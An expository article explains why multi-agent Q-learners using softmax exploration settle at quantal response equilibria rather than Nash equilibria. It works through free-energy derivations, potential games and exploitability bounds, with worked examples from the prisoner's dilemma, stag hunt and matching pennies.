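# Why learners that explore with a softmax rule need not settle on Nash equilibrium: free energy, bounded rationality and quantal response equilibrium

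## Games, learning agents and exploration by softmax

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant earns depends on what the others do. Its best-known solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can earn more by changing only their own. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program improves its choices through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. When several such programs learn side by side in the same game, they often do not end up at a Nash equilibrium, even though each moves towards whatever earns it more. One common reason is that many of them explore with the softmax rule, which makes better-looking actions more likely but gives every action some chance of being chosen.

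The prisoner's dilemma is a simple example. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, had two learning programs play this game repeatedly with a fixed amount of softmax exploration. When the programs gave no weight to future rewards, each ended up cooperating with a probability of about 0.227. More practice would not have removed this cooperation, because the learning process settles at that probability.

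### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

A normal-form game consists of a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A game with two players fits in a table called the payoff matrix. In the matrix for the prisoner's dilemma, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
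|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of the player's actions. A pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. For the games considered here, a strategy is the same thing as what machine-learning researchers call a "policy". A strategy profile specifies one strategy for every player.

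The expected payoff of a profile is the average of the payoffs in the matrix, weighted by the probability of each cell. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a case in which the row player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.25. The players randomise independently, so mutual cooperation has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the other cells' probabilities are calculated in the same way. The row player expects 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. The column player, who defects more often, expects 2.625.

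A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the strategies the others are currently using. If the column player cooperates a quarter of the time, cooperation earns the row player 0.75 on average and defection earns 2, so the row player's best response is to defect always. A row player who switches to it from the even mix gains 2 − 1.375 = 0.625. Game theorists call the largest gain of this kind a player's exploitability. Because the expected payoff is linear in a player's own probabilities, at least one pure action is always a best response, and a mix is a best response only when all the actions in it are tied for best.

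At a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so everyone's exploitability is zero. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would be better for both players, but either player could then gain 2 by defecting.

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever pair of sides they show, the loser would have done better with the other side. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability one half, which leaves each indifferent between the two sides. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose among their strategies at random.

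The definition only sets a condition on a profile. To explain how players would come to satisfy it, we need a learning rule.

### Estimating values and choosing actions

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced, is among the most widely used of these rules. In its simplest, "stateless" form the learner faces the same choice every round and keeps one number per action, Q(i), as an estimate of what action i earns. After taking action i and receiving the reward r(i), it makes the update

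Q(i) := Q(i) + α [r(i) − Q(i)].

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. If Q(i) is 2, the reward is 5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. The estimates for actions not taken do not change. Over many updates, Q(i) becomes a running average in which recent rewards count for more. At α = 0.01, the rate that Goll and colleagues used, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 further updates of the same action. Their full version also adds to each reward the learner's highest current estimate, multiplied by a discount factor that sets how much future rewards count. With a discount factor of zero, it reduces to the update above, and the figure of 0.227 comes from that case.

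The update does not specify which action to take. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, can settle early on an inferior action. Suppose that both estimates start at 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, that the opponent always cooperates, and that the learner happens to cooperate first. Its payoff of 3 raises its estimate for cooperation to 0.03, so a greedy learner cooperates from then on and never discovers that defecting gives a payoff of 5. A learner has to try actions with lower estimates to find out whether they are actually worse.

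The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration or the logit response, does this by turning the estimates into probabilities. Kianercy and Galstyan (2018), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, write the probability of choosing action i as

x(i) = exp(Q(i)/T) / Σₖ exp(Q(k)/T),

where the sum runs over all the actions and T is a positive number, the temperature. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of finding a system in a state of given energy. Economists usually work with the precision λ = 1/T instead, and Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, calls the same quantity the intensity of choice. High precision and low temperature are one and the same.

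To see what the temperature does, take three actions whose estimated values are 3, 2 and 0.

| T | λ | Action worth 3 | Action worth 2 | Action worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.480 | 0.344 | 0.176 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.342 | 0.280 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.334 | 0.328 |

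At T = 0.1 the learner is effectively greedy, taking the second-best action about once in 22,000 choices. At T = 100 it chooses almost uniformly at random. In between, it often makes errors that lose little reward and seldom makes errors that lose a lot. At T = 1, for example, it picks the action worth 2 about seven times as often as the action worth 0. Epsilon-greedy exploration, the usual alternative, takes the action that looks best except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it draws from all the actions with equal probability, so it picks a much worse action as often as a slightly worse one.

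The ratio of the softmax probabilities of actions i and j is exp((Q(i) − Q(j))/T). The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between values, so adding 10 to every payoff doesn't change them. Temperature is in units of payoff, so doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving T. With payoffs in dollars, a temperature of 1 is high in a game played for cents and low in one played for thousands.

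Practitioners often lower the temperature as learning goes on, which they call annealing, but Goll and colleagues and Barfuss keep it constant. At a constant temperature no action's probability ever reaches zero, which partly explains what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is worth 1 more than cooperation against an opponent who always defects, 2 more against one who always cooperates, and something in between against any mixture. At T = 1 the softmax rule converts an advantage of 1 into a cooperation probability of 0.269, and an advantage of 2 into 0.119. Once the estimates are accurate, each program must therefore cooperate between 12 and 27 per cent of the time, and each one's exact rate depends on the other's. The pair of rates that satisfies both requirements is a quantal response equilibrium, and in this game each program's rate is 0.227.

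### Why several learners differ from one

When a single agent learns in an unchanging environment, each action's rewards always come from the same distribution, so with enough trials the agent's estimates approach the true averages. This is no longer guaranteed when a second agent is also learning. Kianercy and Galstyan stress that each agent's environment then keeps changing as the others learn. Garrido-Merchán similarly notes that the common practice of treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct if their strategies are frozen, but not while they are still learning.

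In the prisoner's dilemma the effect is mild: when one player defects more often, the other cooperates slightly more often. If the column player cooperates with probability y, the row player expects 3y from cooperating and 1 + 4y from defecting. When y falls from 0.5 to 0.25, these values drop from 1.5 and 3 to 0.75 and 2. Defection is still better, but its advantage shrinks from 1.5 to 1.25, so at T = 1 the row player's softmax probability of cooperating rises from 0.182 to 0.223.

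In other games, the ranking of the actions can change. In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. If the partner hunts the stag with probability y, hunting the stag earns 1 + 3y on average, which is more than 3 only when y exceeds two thirds. If the partner's exploration lowers y from 0.7 to 0.6, the hare becomes the better choice, but the other hunter's estimates will take a while to reflect this because they were built up from earlier rounds.

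Researchers call this the moving-target problem. Goll and colleagues found a severe case when they set the discount factor to 0.8, so that the programs also counted future rewards. In one run the programs started out cooperating with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 and seemed to converge on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. Then, after a lopsided phase in which one program almost always defected, the pair fell into oscillations that went on indefinitely. This happens because the programs' estimates lag behind their opponents' behavior. A program that mostly defects updates its estimate for defection constantly but its estimate for cooperation rarely, so the latter still reflects how the opponent used to behave. By the time that estimate catches up, the opponent has begun to change again.

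### What it means to settle

An observer who stopped that run after a million steps would have wrongly reported that the programs had settled on cooperation. "Settling" also has several meanings, and learners can settle in one sense but not in another, however long the run lasts.

In the most direct sense, convergence means that the probabilities with which the players actually choose their actions approach fixed numbers, as when the two programs settle at 0.227. In a simulation with a constant learning rate, the probabilities hover around their limit because every new reward shifts the estimates a little. They converge exactly in the equations that replace random rewards with their averages.

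Sometimes only the time averages converge. Garrido-Merchán simulates matching pennies under fictitious play, an older learning rule in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. After 20,000 rounds, both players had chosen heads with frequency 0.5025, very close to the equilibrium value of 0.5. Yet no single round was an equilibrium, because both players chose a side with certainty and the loser would have gained 2 by choosing the other side. If policies converge, their averages must too, but this example shows that averages can converge when policies do not.

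Finally, the highest-valued actions may stop changing. Goll and colleagues describe this as the typical reading in reinforcement learning, where the program is taken to have learned the action with the highest estimate and exploration is a means of finding it. By this test, the two programs in the prisoner's dilemma reach the Nash equilibrium. Defection is worth more against any opponent, so with accurate estimates both programs rank it first, although they still cooperate in 23 per cent of rounds.

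That reading is reasonable if exploration will be switched off after training. It is a poor guide to what the players earn while they are still exploring, and it can mislead even afterwards, because the players learned their estimates against opponents who were also exploring. For example, a stag hunter whose partner explored so much that y stayed below two thirds will have learned to prefer the hare, even though the stag is the better choice with a partner who always hunts it. From here on, "settle" therefore means that the policies in use converge, except where the text explicitly discusses averages or highest-valued actions.

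## Why a softmax learner minimises free energy instead of energy

A softmax learner with accurate payoff estimates still doesn't choose the best action every time. Its choice probabilities minimise free energy, which combines payoff with randomness.

Take one learner whose actions have fixed average payoffs r(i), and let p(i) be the probability of action i. The energy of the strategy p is its expected payoff with the sign reversed, −Σ p(i) r(i), so low energy means high payoff. Its entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), measures how spread out it is. Entropy is 0 for a pure strategy and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy:

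F(p) = −Σ p(i) r(i) + T Σ p(i) ln p(i).

The names come from thermodynamics, where Helmholtz free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at constant temperature. In *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) point out that theories of decision-making have borrowed the mathematical form of free energy but not its physical motivation.

### Deriving the softmax rule

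The strategy with the lowest energy always takes the best action. To find the strategy with the lowest free energy, vary the probabilities while keeping their sum at 1. The standard method is to add a term μ(Σ p(i) − 1) to F, where μ is a Lagrange multiplier, and to set the derivative with respect to each p(i) to zero:

−r(i) + T ln p(i) + T + μ = 0.

Solving for the probability gives

p(i) = exp(r(i)/T) × exp(−1 − μ/T).

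The second factor is the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to 1, it must equal 1/Z, where Z = Σₖ exp(r(k)/T). The solution is therefore p\*(i) = exp(r(i)/T)/Z, which is the softmax rule.

This solution is the only minimum. The second derivative of F with respect to p(i) is T/p(i), which is positive, and the mixed second derivatives are zero, so F is strictly convex and cannot have two minima. The minimum also gives every action a positive probability. The slope of p ln p tends to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so shifting a little probability to an unused action always lowers F, however bad the action is.

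To get the minimum value, take logarithms of the solution: T ln p\*(i) = r(i) − T ln Z. When this goes into F, the payoffs cancel and leave F(p\*) = −T ln Z. Doing the same for an arbitrary strategy p gives

F(p) = −T ln Z + T Σ p(i) ln [p(i)/p\*(i)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. As Gottwald and Braun note, Jensen's inequality shows that it is never negative, and it is zero only if p equals p\*. This confirms without calculus that p\* minimises free energy, and the sum also gives the excess free energy of any other strategy.

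Equivalently, the softmax strategy has the highest entropy of all strategies with the same expected payoff. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 and T = 1, the softmax strategy has an average payoff of 2.635 and an entropy of 0.714. Taking the best action with probability 0.878 and the worst one otherwise gives the same average payoff, but an entropy of 0.370.

### One learner with two actions

Suppose one action has a payoff of 1, the other has a payoff of 0, and T = 0.5. The softmax probability of the better action is e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881. The table compares this strategy with some alternatives.

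| Probability of better action | Energy | Entropy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 0.693 | −0.847 |
| 0.7 | −0.700 | 0.611 | −1.005 |
| 0.881 | −0.881 | 0.365 | −1.063 |
| 0.95 | −0.950 | 0.199 | −1.049 |
| 0.99 | −0.990 | 0.056 | −1.018 |
| 1 | −1.000 | 0 | −1.000 |

Energy falls down the table, but free energy is lowest where the better action has probability 0.881. Compared with always taking the better action, the softmax strategy loses 0.119 in payoff and gains 0.5 × 0.365 = 0.183 from entropy. Moving the first 0.01 of probability to the worse action lowers the payoff by 0.01 and adds 0.028 through entropy. Each further shift of the same size adds less entropy, and below 0.881 the loss in payoff is larger than the gain from entropy.

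All of this holds whether or not the program calculates an entropy. Kianercy and Galstyan average the rewards of Q-learning over short intervals and let the intervals shrink, which gives a differential equation for the probabilities. For one learner with fixed payoffs, they show that the rest point is the distribution that physicists assign to a system whose states have energies −r(i). They also state that the equation minimises F, which they describe as "resembling" free energy. Differentiating F along the path confirms this. In their units of time, F falls at a rate equal to the variance of r(i) − T ln p(i) across the actions, weighted by their probabilities. F stops falling only when this quantity is the same for every action in use. If the learner started with all its actions in use, that happens only at the softmax strategy.

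### Two players, two free energies

In a game, the payoffs to the row player's actions depend on the column player's strategy, so the row player's free energy does too. If a(i, j) is the row player's payoff when row plays i and column plays j, then

F_row(x, y) = −Σᵢⱼ x(i) a(i, j) y(j) + T Σᵢ x(i) ln x(i),

where x and y are the two strategies. The column player has a similar function with its own payoffs and its own entropy.

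The derivation above still applies if y stays fixed. Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, sets up one such function per player, for any number of players, and shows that a set of coupled softmax distributions solves them jointly. At least one solution always exists. Each player's function has a single minimum when the other players' strategies are fixed, but Wolpert notes that convexity does not guarantee this when all the strategies vary together.

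When both players learn, the row player's own adjustments lower its free energy, but the column player's adjustments change what the row player's actions earn. This can raise the row player's free energy by more than its own adjustments lower it, because the column player's learning rule does not use the row player's payoffs.

The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, at T = 1, shows how large this second effect can be. If both players start by cooperating with probability 0.5, each has a free energy of −2.943. If only the row player learned, their free energy would fall to −3.201. If both learn, each ends up cooperating with probability 0.227, and each player's free energy ends at −2.164, higher than it started, even though both players always adjusted their choices to lower their own free energy.

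| Prisoner's dilemma, T = 1 | Probability of cooperating | Payoff to each | Free energy of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose evenly | 0.500 | 2.250 | −2.943 |
| Each minimises its own free energy | 0.227 | 1.629 | −2.164 |
| Both minimise the sum of the two | 0.802 | 2.762 | −3.260 |

The last row comes from another case Wolpert considers, in which a single function contains all the players' payoffs. The function's minimum also consists of softmax distributions, but each player's probabilities depend on how its actions affect the others' payoffs. We have no reason to expect independent learners to behave this way, because each one updates only on its own reward.

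### Why learners need not cool into a ground state

A physical system that cools slowly enough tends to end up in its ground state, the state with the lowest energy. But in the prisoner's dilemma, learners approach the state with the highest total energy as their temperature T falls. That state is mutual defection, where the payoffs add up to 2. Total energy is lowest under mutual cooperation, where the payoffs add up to 6.

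The analogy can be made to hold in this game because the prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, meaning that a single function, different from the total, gives what each player gains by changing its own action. The physics can apply exactly to such games. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) observes that players who revise one at a time by the softmax rule follow the same random process as a standard model of a physical system relaxing to thermal equilibrium.

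Matching pennies has no single function G that changes by exactly as much as a player's own free energy whenever only that player changes strategy. Let x and y now be the probabilities with which row and column show heads. The row player's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1), and the column player's is the negative of that. Differentiating the row player's free energy with respect to x and then y gives −4, while the column player's gives +4. The mixed derivative of G would have to equal both, which is impossible. Changing the temperature doesn't alter this, because each entropy term involves only one player's strategy and drops out of the mixed derivative.

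Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, give the general form of this test. They collect the second derivatives of the players' losses in a matrix and define a potential game as one in which this matrix is symmetric. Their simplest counterexample has two players who control one number each, x and y, with losses xy and −xy. If each player follows the gradient of their own loss downhill in infinitesimal steps, (x, y) circles the origin forever at a constant distance. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test with a score for how close a game is to a potential game, and matching pennies scores exactly zero.

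To see the conflict in numbers, let the players of matching pennies take turns at T = 0.5, each switching to its softmax response.

| | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Row's free energy | Column's free energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.800 | −0.347 | −0.250 | −0.597 |
| Row responds | 0.917 | 0.800 | −0.643 | 0.250 | −0.393 |
| Column responds | 0.917 | 0.034 | 0.633 | −0.851 | −0.218 |

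Each move lowers the mover's free energy and raises the other player's by more, so the sum rises both times. Full jumps exaggerate the conflict. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that softmax learners do settle in matching pennies when they adjust gradually, but a common free energy cannot be the reason.

With many players, the link to free energy depends on whether they affect one another equally. Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2023), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, study softmax Q-learners that each choose +1 or −1. Agent i's payoff is its own choice multiplied by a weighted sum of the others' choices, where the weight J(i, j) is the effect of j on i. If J(i, j) = J(j, i) for every pair, the conditions for a rest point are the same as those for a minimum of the free energy of a system of interacting magnetic spins. The standard model of such a system always has this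 symmetry, because the effects of two spins on each other come from the same energy term. Games need not have it. Matching pennies, for example, is the two-agent case with J(1, 2) = 1 and J(2, 1) = −1. Without the symmetry one can still write down the equations for a quantal response equilibrium, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues stress that equilibrium statistical mechanics no longer describes the system.

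Even with symmetric weights, the agents usually miss the ground state. When the weights were random and the agents learned slowly and without noise, their payoffs averaged about 1.40 each, compared with 1.53 in the best possible arrangement. They got stuck at one of very many inferior rest points.

Bouchaud (2026) writes in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* that large systems whose parts affect one another asymmetrically typically oscillate endlessly or become chaotic. This does not carry over to games with two players and two actions, where gradual softmax learners always converge.

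### Games with several states

So far the learner has faced the same choice every round, but in many environments an action also affects which situation, or state, comes next. Barfuss extends the principle to such games by replacing the payoff r(i) with q(s, i), the value of taking action i in state s. This value combines the immediate reward with the discounted value of the next state, averaged over what the other agents do. Each agent then has a separate free energy for every state. At a rest point, its policy in state s is the softmax of q(s, i), and the free energy for that state is at its minimum, −T ln Z(s).

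Barfuss restricts the principle to the effect of the current action in the current state. It leaves out what the same policy will do when the environment returns to that state. For example, in the prosperous state of one of Barfuss's test environments, a single agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a risky one that usually gives 1. One time in five, the risky action instead gives no reward and moves the environment into a degraded state, where the agent gets no reward until the environment recovers. The value of playing safe now includes later rewards in the prosperous state, which depend on how often the agent will take the risk then. Changing the policy in the prosperous state therefore changes the values q for that state, but the minimisation treats them as constants.

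In the multi-state case, q counts later rewards but not later entropy, so the agent does not minimise a single free energy over its whole future. The multi-state result also does not guarantee that several agents will settle. In a two-state version of matching pennies, Barfuss's averaged learning equations spiral into the equilibrium at a temperature of 0.04 and a discount factor of 0.75. At a temperature of about 0.022 and a discount factor of 0.55, with slower learning, they follow a closed orbit instead.

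### The other free energy

The term "free energy" also appears in Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of the brain, but there it refers to a different quantity, variational free energy. This measures how poorly a set of beliefs fits a probability model of the world and the observed data, and minimising it brings the beliefs closer to those that Bayes' rule prescribes. Gottwald and Braun show that the two quantities have the same algebraic form, because replacing the probability model with exp(r(i)/T) turns variational free energy into F/T. In the softmax case, however, p describes how often a learner takes each action, and the energy is a payoff that the game supplies. Some researchers apply Friston's approach to games, where the same coupling between players arises. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, found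 that agents guided by their own expected free energy do not necessarily minimise it for the group.

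## Quantal response equilibrium and its distance from Nash equilibrium

When every player explores by softmax, learning can stop only at a strategy profile where each player's strategy minimises that player's own free energy. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) defined such profiles in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to model people who usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. They called them quantal response equilibria (QRE), after statistical models of "quantal" choice, in which a person picks one of several separate options with probabilities that depend on how attractive each one is. The definition allows many kinds of noisy response, but below, QRE means the logit version, which uses softmax.

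### A fixed point of noisy responses

In a QRE, player k uses action i with probability

xₖ(i) = exp(rₖ(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(rₖ(j)/T),

where rₖ(i) is the expected payoff of action i against the strategies that the other players actually use. Those strategies satisfy the same condition. Each player therefore responds to opponents who make mistakes, and not to idealised opponents who always choose the best action. Players may have different temperatures, but a single T keeps the examples simple.

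The definition is circular, since each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, so we need to show that some profile satisfies it. A QRE is a fixed point of the function that maps each profile to the profile of softmax responses to it, meaning a profile that the function leaves unchanged. This function is continuous, because payoffs vary continuously with the strategies and softmax probabilities vary continuously with the payoffs. It maps the set of profiles to itself, and that set is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses the same argument for other continuous response rules. The argument does not apply directly to Nash equilibrium, because a best response jumps from one action to another when their payoffs cross.

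Brouwer's theorem does not determine how many fixed points there are. The stag hunt described earlier has only one QRE at T = 1, in which each hunter goes for the stag with probability 0.196. At T = 0.25 it has three, with probabilities of about 0.0003, 0.765 and 0.976.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, showed that in any game, if all temperatures are positive, the QRE are exactly the rest points of the averaged Q-learning equations at which every action has positive probability. This result does not establish whether learners will reach those points.

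### A prisoner's dilemma, solved

Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 2, a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y and defecting earns 2 + 2y, so defection is better by 2 − y. If both players cooperate with probability x at T = 1, the condition for a QRE is

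x = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − x)).

This equation has no simple algebraic solution, but repeated substitution solves it numerically. At x = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.182. Substituting that back in gives 0.140, then 0.135, then 0.134, where it stays. There is no other QRE at this temperature.

Each player earns 2 + x² = 2.018 on average, slightly more than the 2 they would earn at the Nash equilibrium of mutual defection. Exploration leads both players to cooperate occasionally. A player's own cooperation lowers their payoff by 0.250 compared with always defecting, but the opponent's cooperation raises it by 0.268 compared with facing an opponent who always defects. This net gain depends on the game, since an opponent's mistakes can be harmful in other games.

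### A Nash equilibrium of a different game

Now change the game by paying each player, on top of their usual payoff, T times the entropy of their own strategy. Player k's total payoff becomes

uₖ(x) + T H(xₖ),

where uₖ is the expected payoff in the original game. This is the player's free energy with the sign reversed, so in the changed game the softmax response is each player's only best response. A profile is a Nash equilibrium of the changed game if and only if it is a QRE of the original one, as Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, also state.

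In the example, each player's strategy has an entropy of 0.394, so the total payoff at the QRE is 2.018 + 0.394 = 2.412. A player who switched to pure defection would earn 2.268 and no entropy bonus. This switch is the best deviation in the original game, but it lowers the player's total payoff by 0.144 in the changed game.

This bonus is a way of describing where learners' behavior settles, not something they actually receive. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this description as the definition of a QRE.

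The bonus also gives a player a reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. At a mixed Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game, the player has no such reason, because every action in the mix gives the same expected payoff. In the game with the bonus, any other probabilities would give the player a strictly lower total payoff.

### How much a player could gain by deviating

A QRE player could usually earn more in the original game by always taking the best action. The amount follows from the relation r(i) = T ln x(i) + T ln Z in the previous section, where Z is the sum in the denominator of the softmax rule. The best action is the one with the highest probability, x_max, so it pays T ln x_max + T ln Z. The player's average payoff is

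Σ x(i) r(i) = −T H(x) + T ln Z.

The difference between the two is the player's exploitability:

gain = T H(x) + T ln x_max.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the last term is never positive, and the gain is at most T H(x). With n actions, entropy is at most ln n, so the gain is also at most T ln n. Hussain and colleagues also derive the exact expression. In the prisoner's dilemma at T = 1, it gives 0.394 − 0.144 = 0.250, which matches the payoff lost by cooperating found above. The bounds T H(x) and T ln n are 0.394 and ln 2 = 0.693.

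The same calculation at other temperatures gives the following results.

| T | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff | Gain from deviating | T × entropy | T ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 2.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 2.000 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.347 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 2.018 | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.299 | 2.090 | 0.509 | 1.221 | 1.386 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 2.178 | 0.666 | 3.404 | 3.466 |

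The entropy bound is close at low temperatures and loose at high ones. At T = 5 both actions are nearly equally likely, so entropy is near its maximum, but a player who always defected would gain only 0.666. No QRE reaches the bound T ln n in a game where players have at least two actions. Entropy equals ln n only when all actions have the same probability, which means they have the same payoff and no player can gain by switching. With two actions, the largest possible gain is about 0.28T.

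The bound T ln n is useful because one can calculate it without solving the game. With ten actions, for example, a temperature of 0.004 guarantees that no player at a QRE could gain as much as 0.01 by deviating. The bound also grows slowly with the number of actions, and at a given temperature it is only three times as large for a thousand actions as for ten.

Learners are rarely exactly at a QRE, so the bound also needs to be useful near one. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) extends it to arbitrary profiles by adding a second term, proportional to the slope of the player's entropy-adjusted payoff along directions that keep the probabilities summing to 1. At a QRE this slope is zero, so only T ln n remains.

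### A small gain can go with a large distance

These bounds limit how much payoff a player loses, but not how far the player's probabilities are from those of a Nash equilibrium. When two actions have nearly equal expected payoffs, moving a large amount of probability from one to the other barely changes the player's expected payoff.

A quantal response equilibrium can have low exploitability and still be far from Nash equilibrium in both behavior and payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation pays each player 10, mutual defection pays each 0.1, a lone defector earns 10.1 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Defection is better by exactly 0.1 whatever the opponent does, so at T = 1 each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.475 and earns 4.80 on average. Switching to pure defection would gain either player less than 0.05, about 1 per cent of what they earn.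 In the only Nash equilibrium, both players always defect and earn 0.1 each.

With only two actions, an action that is always worse can never have a probability above one half in a QRE. With more actions, feedback between the players can move a QRE further from Nash equilibrium. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe two firms that each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit. The other has to match that price and sells a fraction α of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium for any α below 1 is for both to charge 60. But when α is 0.8, being undercut costs a firm little, and a high price is profitable if the rival's price is also high. Noise raises one firm's prices, which makes higher prices more attractive to the other firm, and its response in turn makes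 them more attractive to the first. At a precision taken from an earlier experiment on a different game, the average QRE price is 128 when α is 0.8 and 78 when α is 0.2.

QRE and Nash equilibria are also close at low temperature in another sense. *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium* (2019) considers all payoff functions for a given set of players and actions, and pairs each payoff function with its equilibria. At high precision, the set of pairs for logit equilibrium is uniformly close to the set for Nash equilibrium. A QRE may thus be far from every Nash equilibrium of its own game but near a Nash equilibrium of a game with slightly different payoffs, because a small change in payoffs can move Nash equilibria a long way. In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, if each player received an extra 0.1 for cooperating, both actions would always give the same payoff,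 and cooperating with probability 0.475 would be an exact Nash equilibrium.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

In the prisoner's dilemma, exploration moves both players from a pure equilibrium towards even mixing. The effect is less obvious in a game whose Nash equilibrium is already mixed. *Quantal response equilibria*, from the documentation of Gambit, a software package for computing equilibria, uses a version of matching pennies that the economist Jack Ochs tested in an experiment published in 1995. The row player wins if the two choices match, and wins four times as much when both players choose the first action as when both choose the second.

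| | Column plays first | Column plays second |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays first** | 1.1141, 0 | 0, 1.1141 |
| **Row plays second** | 0, 1.1141 | 0.2785, 0 |

Let p be the probability that row plays its first action, and q the probability that column plays its first action. At the Nash equilibrium, row must be indifferent, so 1.1141q = 0.2785(1 − q), which gives q = 0.2. Column must also be indifferent, which requires p = 0.5.

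In a QRE, p and q must satisfy two softmax equations at once. The solutions below for precisions 1, 2 and 3 come from Gambit, and those for 10 and 100 come from solving the same equations.

| Precision λ | T | Row plays first (p) | Column plays first (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.617 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.558 | 0.217 |
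| 100 | 0.01 | 0.506 | 0.200 |
| Nash | | 0.500 | 0.200 |

As precision rises, column's probability falls steadily from 0.5 to its Nash value. Row's probability is 0.5 at both extremes of precision and higher everywhere in between. More exploration therefore doesn't always bring a player closer to even mixing. Row mixes more evenly at precision 1 than at precision 3, but less evenly at precision 1 than at precision 100.

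The repeated substitution that solved the prisoner's dilemma would fail for part of this table. If the players take turns switching to their softmax responses, they approach the QRE at precision 1, but at precision 3 they overshoot it by more each time and end up oscillating around it. Gambit instead starts from uniform play at precision 0 and follows the path of solutions as precision rises. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) recommends following this path, called the principal branch, instead of using repeated substitution.

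### Why a player's own payoffs matter

This game became important in the study of QRE because row departs from 0.5. At the Nash equilibrium, row's mix has to make column indifferent, so it depends only on column's payoffs. Suppose row initially won 0.2785 for a match on either action. Nash equilibrium and QRE would then both predict that each player mixes evenly. If the prize for matching on the first action rises to 1.1141, the Nash prediction for row stays at 0.5 and only the prediction for column changes. It is hard to believe that anyone who responds to rewards would not play the first action more often, and in most rounds of Ochs's experiment the people playing row did favor it.

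In a QRE, row responds to the difference between row's own payoffs, so at precision 1 the larger prize raises p from 0.5 to 0.587, and column reacts by lowering q from 0.5 to 0.452. Goeree and colleagues proved in 2005 that p and q move in these directions under any rule, softmax or not, that makes players choose an action more often when its payoff rises and choose better actions more often than worse ones.

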